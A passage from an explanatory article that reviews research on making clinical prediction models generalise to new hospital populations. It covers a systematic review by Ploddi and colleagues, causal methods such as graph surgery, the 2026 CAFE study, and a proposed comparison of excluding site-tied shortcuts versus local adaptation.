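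Developers get little help from the research literature in choosing between these policies. Ploddi and colleagues searched four databases in August 2023 for methods that make clinical prediction models work in new populations. They found 1,761 articles, read 172 in full and included 13. They added four papers from citations and one by Bellamy and colleagues, which they already knew but their search had missed. Of the 18 papers, 14 developed or extended a method and four focused on applying machine learning.

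Methods that used causal knowledge depended on strong assumptions, above all that the causal graph was correct. Methods based on data alone also had mixed results. One paper combined models from five American healthcare databases. They ranked patients better in a database not used to develop them, but their predicted risks were poorly calibrated. Another paper reweighted training patients to resemble the new population, which consistently improved the ranking of patients by sepsis risk but did not always make the predicted risks more accurate.

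The review describes graph surgery as more stable than ordinary regression across various shifts. Its evidence comes from simulations and the bicycle rental data, where the surgery estimator had the lowest error in several tests. Neither involved real patients, so this is weak support for using the method in a hospital.

Ploddi and colleagues consider testing the methods on simulated and real datasets with different kinds of shift the most important next step. Their review could not compare exclusion with local adaptation because it left out methods that update a finished model. It also left out images and text, where many site-tied shortcuts occur.

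A later study, *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026), tests a system that favors likely causes without excluding other predictors. The system creates new predictors by combining existing ones. An algorithm first draws a causal graph from the data and sorts the predictors into direct causes, indirect causes and others. The system then earns a larger reward for improvements that use likely causes. On data that differed from the training data, its performance fell, in the best case, a quarter as much as that of a similar system without causal guidance.

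"Up to" describes the most favourable result, and the comparison was with another way of creating predictors, not with a model from which experts had removed shortcuts. The main version also assumes no unmeasured common causes, which is doubtful in most hospital data. Still, the result fits the blood-test example, where reducing an unreliable predictor's weight worked better than excluding it.

No study yet seems to have compared the main policies directly at real hospitals. In such a study, experts would name the site-tied shortcuts before training. Researchers would then train one model with every predictor and another without those shortcuts, and test both at several new hospitals, before and after each hospital adapted the models to its own data.
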